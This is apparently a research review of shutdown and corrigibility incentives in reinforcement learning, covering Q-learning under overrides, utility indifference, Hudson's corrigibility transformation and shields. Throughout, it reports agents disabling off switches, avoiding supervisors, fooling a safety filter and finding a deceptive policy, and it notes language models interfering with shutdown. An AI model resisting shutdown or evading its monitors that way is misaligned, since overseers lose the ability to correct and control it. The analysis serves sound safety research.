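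Ignoring overrides can make an agent less cautious, because its estimates assume that it will finish whatever it starts. For example, a robot might be able to carry a heavy load down a short flight of stairs or along a longer ramp, but will drop the load if somebody stops it on the stairs. If stops are common, the robot should take the ramp. Q-learning assigns the loss to the stop rather than to the choice of stairs, so the robot continues to prefer the stairs.

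Whether such an agent counts as corrigible depends on the definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts two. The narrower one, from Elliott Thornley, requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. A Q-learner under a forced override can meet this definition if the task gives it no other reason to interfere with the button. The broader definition, which Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, also requires the agent to avoid deception and to preserve and repair its safety measures, none of which Q-learning gives it a reason to do.

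### The same gap in utility indifference

Utility indifference, an older proposal by Stuart Armstrong, leaves a similar gap. It pays the agent compensation when a shutdown request arrives. If $R^N$ is the reward for the agent's normal task and $R^S$ is the reward for shutting down properly, the compensation is

$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0].$$

The compensation equals what the agent would otherwise expect to lose. Its first decision therefore maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, the expected reward from its task on the assumption that no request comes. Q-learning makes much the same assumption about overrides, but the assumption comes from its update rule, and nobody has to calculate a compensation.

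In both cases, the agent has no reason to prevent the intervention or prepare for it. Carey and Everitt note that an agent with utility indifference may create subagents that nobody can shut down, and that it need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an earlier paper by Carey, shows that small incentives can upset the agent's indifference in a simple version of the scheme. If avoiding the shutdown button gives the agent slightly less utility than letting the human press it, the agent allows the shutdown. If the agent has some minor use for the button's parts, it has a reason to dismantle the button.

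Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, closes part of the gap. It scores a policy on two hypothetical cases, one in which an outside intervention rules out a shutdown request and one in which it produces a request:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

The agent can't improve its score by influencing whether a shutdown request comes, but it has to be ready for one, which gives it a reason to keep the switch working and avoid uncontrollable subagents. It still has no reason to keep the human informed. To prove that causal indifference leads to shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt have to assume that the resulting policy ensures vigilance and caution.

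They also propose imposing obedience, vigilance and caution directly as constraints. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown request.

### Removing the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea behind causal indifference. They focus on what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not protect them, because an agent can still manipulate them to get clicks.

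Their method predicts how the delicate state would develop if the agent took a default action. The agent then scores every other action as though the delicate state would still develop that way. Since no action can improve its score by changing the delicate state, the instrumental control incentive disappears.

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, this would remove the reason for the polarising phase. A right-wing item shown to the strong-left user would still get 0.1 clicks on average, but the agent would get no credit for later left-wing clicks caused by a change in the user's opinions, so left-wing items would score better from the start.

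This resembles what Q-learning does with overrides. In both cases, the agent learns the best policy for a causal diagram that lacks an arrow for a real-world influence, and the analyst has to read the agent's incentives from that diagram. Q-learning omits the arrow as a by-product of its update rule, while Farquhar and colleagues remove theirs on purpose. Their approach takes more work because, beyond a single time step, a designer cannot identify the necessary effect from experiments alone and must have a causal model of how recommendations change people.

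The agent may also change the delicate state as a side effect. For example, if ordinary left-wing items also made left-wing users more extreme, an agent with a path-specific objective could polarise them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the state to be stable, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to do harm, but describe proving stability as an open challenge.

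### Letting the agent refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead leaves the agent free to refuse correction but gives it more reward for accepting. The October 2025 version cites Carey and Everitt as well as Orseau and Armstrong, but not the modified-action paper or *Agent Incentives*. Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's method works only if the state excludes the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The same objection applies to Langlois and Everitt's result to the extent that it relies on keeping the override separate from the environment.

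Hudson's agent chooses an ordinary action $a$ together with a decision to accept or reject any update to its goal, where shutdown counts as an update. Rejecting costs nothing. The transformation then replaces the original reward with

$$R_C(s, a_i, s') = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1),$$

where $i=1$ means accept, $i=0$ means reject, and $\delta$ is a positive bonus. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the return the agent could expect under its original goal $G$ if it took action $a$ and rejected updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it rejects them, and it maximises only the immediate reward.

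Suppose completing a task is worth 10, disabling the off switch first subtracts 1 from the reward, and the bonus is 2. A human is about to request shutdown.

| Action | Response to request | Value under original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task | Reject | 10 | 10 |
| Start the task | Accept | 0 | 12 |
| Disable switch, then start | Reject | 9 | 9 |
| Disable switch, then start | Accept | 9 | 11 |

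Under the original goal, the agent does best by starting the task and ignoring the request. Because it can refuse without penalty, disabling the switch would waste effort. The transformed reward preserves that ranking of actions and adds a bonus for accepting the request, so the agent starts the task and stops when asked. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include preventing updates as an end in itself. It also doesn't reduce performance before an update signal arrives, provided that the way the world responds to the agent doesn't otherwise depend on the agent's goal.

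Hudson tested the method on a version of the off-switch grid with two shutdown tiles. One sent legitimate shutdown signals and the other illegitimate ones, and each had a button to disable it. The agent was supposed to disable only the illegitimate tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed reward accepted legitimate shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% when only the legitimate one was. Since the legitimate tile sent its signal 90% of the time, these rates were about as high as possible. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. When both tiles were active, agents that could not refuse a signal disabled the legitimate tile instead in 62.5% of runs.

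In another grid, agents earned reward for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, a standard agent rejected the update about 95% of the time, while the transformed agent accepted it about 98% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit. A large bonus for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce. Both grids are small, and Hudson calls the results preliminary.

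The transformation only partly solves the problem of the button on the shortest path. It discourages an agent from disabling the switch only if doing so reduces the agent's return on its original goal, and Hudson therefore recommends designing shutdown channels so that disrupting them does reduce it. If disabling the switch saved a step, $Q_G(s,a_0)$ would include that saving and the agent would disable it. Hudson also says that the transformation addresses only one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, shutting down on request. The other two, keeping the human informed and making shutdown harmless, would have to come from the original goal.

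## Which assumptions limit the result?

The claim that a Q-learner ends up ignoring its overseer rests on Proposition 2 and four convergence theorems. Proposition 2 describes the solution of an equation, whether or not any training run reaches it. The theorems give conditions under which training reaches that solution. They cover finite environments, learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and training that never ends. Some ordinary kinds of supervision do not meet the theorems' conditions.

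### An action the supervisor always blocks

Theorem 5 covers any algorithm that updates a table of values by the rule

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha_t(s,a)\,\big[R + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}(S',A') - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ a next action. The algorithms differ only in how they pick $A'$. According to the theorem, the table converges to the solution of the algorithm's own equation if such a solution exists, if the rule for picking $A'$ settles down, and if for every state and action

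$$\sum_t \alpha_t(s,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t(s,a)^2 < \infty.$$

The condition on the first sum lets an estimate move as far as needed from a bad starting value, and the condition on the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for noise to average out. Since $\alpha_t(s,a)$ is zero whenever the environment doesn't execute $a$ in $s$, the first sum can be infinite only if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often. Theorems 6, 7 and 8 apply this requirement to Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa. The two Sarsa theorems also require random exploration to fade away.

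In an ordinary MDP, a designer can usually ensure that every action keeps being taken by having the agent occasionally act at random. Langlois and Everitt point out that this may not work in a MAMDP, because a supervisor who always blocks an action will block it even when the agent proposes it at random.

They don't work out the consequences, which a small example can show. Suppose a car can take a detour worth 2 or a cliff road, where driving on is worth 5 and braking is worth 1 (ignoring discounting). On the cliff road, a supervisor always makes the car brake. Q-learning should learn to prefer the cliff road, since that is the best route without the supervisor. But the car never drives on there, so the Q-table's entry for driving on keeps the initial value the programmer gave it.

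If that number is 0, the highest entry for the cliff road is the 1 for braking, so the car takes the detour. It has learned to avoid its supervisor, as an Empirical Sarsa agent would. If the number is 10 (programmers sometimes set high starting values to encourage exploration), the car takes the cliff road forever, proposing to drive on and earning 1 each time.

This case includes Langlois and Everitt's first example of a MAMDP, a constraint that gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. Proposition 2 still holds there, but Q-learning is not guaranteed to reach the solution that the proposition describes. The guarantee returns if the supervisor occasionally allows the forbidden actions, but that defeats the purpose of the constraint if those actions are dangerous.

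Simulation-Oversight had a leak of this kind. The supervisor's simulation included the agent's random moves, so about one time in 15 the simulated copy didn't exploit and the supervisor let the real action through. Simulating the policy without its random moves would have prevented this.

Shields raise the same difficulty. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested one variant in which agents also updated their values for blocked actions, using a negative reward. These agents did slightly better in training than agents that learned only from executed actions, but an agent penalized for being blocked no longer ignores the shield. When the researchers removed the shield, agents trained with it performed worse and committed more safety violations than agents trained without one, as one would expect, since they had never experienced what the blocked actions lead to.

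Langlois and Everitt's experiments also don't meet all the theorems' conditions. Both versions of Sarsa kept exploring at a constant rate. In the off-switch grid, the learning rate stayed at 0.1, so the sum of its squares is infinite, while the theorems require a finite sum. Shrinking learning rates had spread the negative effect of an interruption through the table of Q-values extremely slowly. The agents still learned the predicted policies, so the results hold to some extent beyond the formal conditions, at least in environments this small.

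### Equations with no solution, or with several

Another problem with empirical Sarsa is that its equations may have no solution, as Langlois and Everitt prove in an appendix. Their counterexample has one state and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode with rewards of 2 and −2, respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The environment executes whichever action the agent chooses, unless the agent's policy picks action 3 with certainty, in which case it executes action 2 instead.

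Action 2 is never the best choice, so a candidate policy picks action 3 with some probability $p$ and action 1 otherwise. For $p<1$,

$$Q(3) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[(1-p)\cdot 2 + p\,Q(3)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(3) = \frac{2.8 - 1.8p}{1 - 0.9p}.$$

This value is 2.8 at $p=0$ and approaches 10 as $p$ approaches 1. It always exceeds the 2 from action 1, so the policy ought to pick action 3 with certainty. But at $p=1$ the override takes effect, and $Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$, which makes action 1 better. Every policy therefore conflicts with its own values. (The formula printed in the appendix drops a discount factor, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

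An agent could appear to perform well here until it is deployed. If it favours action 3 but explores one time in ten, it never picks action 3 with certainty, so the override does not take effect and the expected discounted return is about 5.8. Once the designer turns exploration off for deployment, the override takes effect at the first step and the agent gets −2.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied the broader case in which rewards and transitions depend directly on the agent's policy. They proved that an agent that learns action values can settle only on a ratifiable policy, in which every action the agent takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. At least one ratifiable policy exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy, but there may be none if the response jumps, as the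 appendix's override does at certainty. They expect continuity in many realistic cases because an observer who estimates a policy by sampling its behavior will react gradually.

An agent may never reach a ratifiable policy, even when one exists. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes its highest-valued action never does this, so its policy never settles. Agents that mix their actions more smoothly did settle in many of the problems tested, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which such agents almost surely never do.

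Empirical Sarsa can also have several solutions, although Theorem 5 states that a solution is unique if it exists. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, each with a job worth 1. The supervisor lets the agent do the job only with the probability that the agent's policy gives to that room, and otherwise makes it sit idle, which is worth 0. If the policy always picks the left room, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, so left is the correct choice. The same holds for the right room. Both policies solve the equations, with different values, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge to either one.

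The error occurs where the proof compares the current table with the solution as though both led to the same next action. For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, an older argument corrects this step, because the highest entries of two tables can't differ by more than the tables' largest difference at any single entry. Theorems 6 and 7 therefore still hold, but Theorem 8, on Empirical Sarsa, needs a further assumption.

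In a MAMDP, the policy can affect which action happens but not what that action leads to, so Q-learning has a fixed target. Bell and colleagues' results also apply to Q-learning, but they don't contradict Theorem 6 because they concern environments where the same action can have different results under different policies. In their example, other drivers cut off a self-driving car more often because it has a reputation for caution. Q-learning's guarantee therefore covers a supervisor who replaces actions, but not people who treat the agent differently because of what they expect it to do.

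*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes up Bell and colleagues' result, but neither paper cites the modified-action paper. Aryal and colleagues' agent scores each candidate policy by its expected reward in the worst case the agent considers possible, instead of valuing actions separately. They tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1, untouched. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. However, it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the implementation handles only problems whose state doesn't change.

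Scoring whole policies also has a cost for oversight, since it is how evolution strategies found the deceptive policy in Simulation-Oversight.

### Which action goes into the record?

A Q-learner learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a supervisor modifies the agent's action, the record could contain either the proposed action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning uses the executed action. They explain that recording the proposed action instead makes the intervention part of the environment's transitions, so Q-learning takes it into account.

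On the cliff road, a proposal to drive on would lead to a stop worth 1. Both proposals would then be worth 1, and the car would take the detour whatever the table's starting values were. For the same reason, a Q-learner that records proposals would avoid the whisky but would have an incentive to disable the off switch.

This conversion is exact when the intervention depends only on the state and the proposed action. If $K(a' \mid a,s)$ is the probability that $a'$ takes effect when the agent proposes $a$, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with transitions

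$$P'_S(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} K(a' \mid a,s)\,P_S(s' \mid s,a'),$$

and with rewards averaged in the same way. A designer could use this to get the right behavior in both grids, by recording proposals after the whisky and executed actions at the off switch. That requires knowing beforehand which interventions the agent should respect and which it should guard against.

Langlois and Everitt say an intervention can be converted only when $P_A$ depends on the policy solely through its action probabilities in the current state. Simulation-Oversight fails this condition because what happens in Real depends on the policy in Sim. The condition is also not quite sufficient. Their bandit that inverts the agent's preferences meets the condition, but the particular action the agent draws has no effect on what happens. Under any given policy, every proposed action has the same average reward, so a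 record of proposals doesn't show which action is better. To convert this bandit, the designer would have to treat the whole set of probabilities as the action.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behavior. They observe that to perform well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever such an environment responds to. A designer who wants the agent to ignore its supervisor is trying to prevent that attention.

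Engineers who build shields have mostly recorded the proposed action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reviewed methods that guarantee safety by changing an agent's actions. Thirteen of the general-purpose methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions use a standard kind of record. Five record the proposed action, six record it with a penalty for proposing something unsafe, and two record the executed action. The result that Q-learning ignores interventions therefore doesn't apply to most of these designs, even if they use Q-learning.

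### Corrections that change more than an action

By definition, $P_A$ changes only which actions take effect, not the reward function or the learner's table. Developers who correct a system often retrain it with a new reward, and Proposition 2 does not cover that case.

If crossing a certain tile prompts an overseer to halve all later rewards, and the state shows whether this has happened, a Q-learning agent will learn that states beyond the tile are worth less. It will go around the tile if the detour loses less reward than crossing would. Hudson's fruit-picking agents avoided supervised fruit in much the same way when they couldn't refuse an update.

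Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) address changes of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they consider agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. Such an agent has a reason to prevent a change to that function if it takes into account that the change would alter its later behavior, but not if it plans as though its behavior would stay the same. The second kind of agent resembles a Q-learner under an override, since both ignore future interventions. But Q-learning's update rule does not make an agent indifferent to changes in its reward function, so a designer would have to build that in.

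### Neural networks and policy gradients

Langlois and Everitt proved their theorems only for tabular learners, and their experiments used a similar setting. Their agents received a single number for the agent's position and the state of the button or whisky, whereas Leike and colleagues' agents received each grid as a two-dimensional array.

In a table, the reward for a forced stop changes only the entry for stopping. A neural network's estimates all share parameters, so the same reward can also shift its estimate for swerving. If a supervisor always blocks an action, the network's estimate for that action can drift as the network learns about other actions.

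The theory fits policy-gradient methods such as PPO less well. These methods assume that the policy itself sampled the actions that earned the reward, and a supervisor that replaces actions violates that assumption. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, but none of their propositions predicts what it or any other policy-gradient method will learn.

Krasowski and colleagues ran the most relevant deep-learning experiments, training agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated drone. They used five algorithms, including a deep version of Q-learning and two versions of PPO, with ten runs per configuration. When the safety function replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, learning from the executed action reduced performance on the drone task, and the effect was especially clear with PPO. Learning from the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward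 and the fewest interventions.

The best-performing method teaches the agent to avoid interventions, which is awkward for a designer who wants the agent to ignore its overseer. Avoiding interventions is harmless if the agent can do so only by acting safely, but it may also be able to evade a human supervisor. Krasowski and colleagues measured rewards and interventions but did not test whether agents would evade or disable a supervisor if they could. Langlois and Everitt do cite one case of evasion, in which William Saunders and colleagues trained an agent behind a learned filter for dangerous actions and the agent learned to fool the filter.

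Recent overviews contain little about these limits. Krasowski and colleagues call for more theory on how shields affect convergence, and note that it is unclear whether policy gradients need a correction in practice. The passage on shields in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers which action to learn from in one sentence of a caption.

Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models interfere with shutdown in simulated tasks, at rates that vary with the model and the wording of its instructions. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls it an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. The studies neither confirm nor refute the theorems, because developers don't train these models with tabular Q-learning, and a shutdown notice sent as text is part of the state the model responds to and doesn't replace the model's action.
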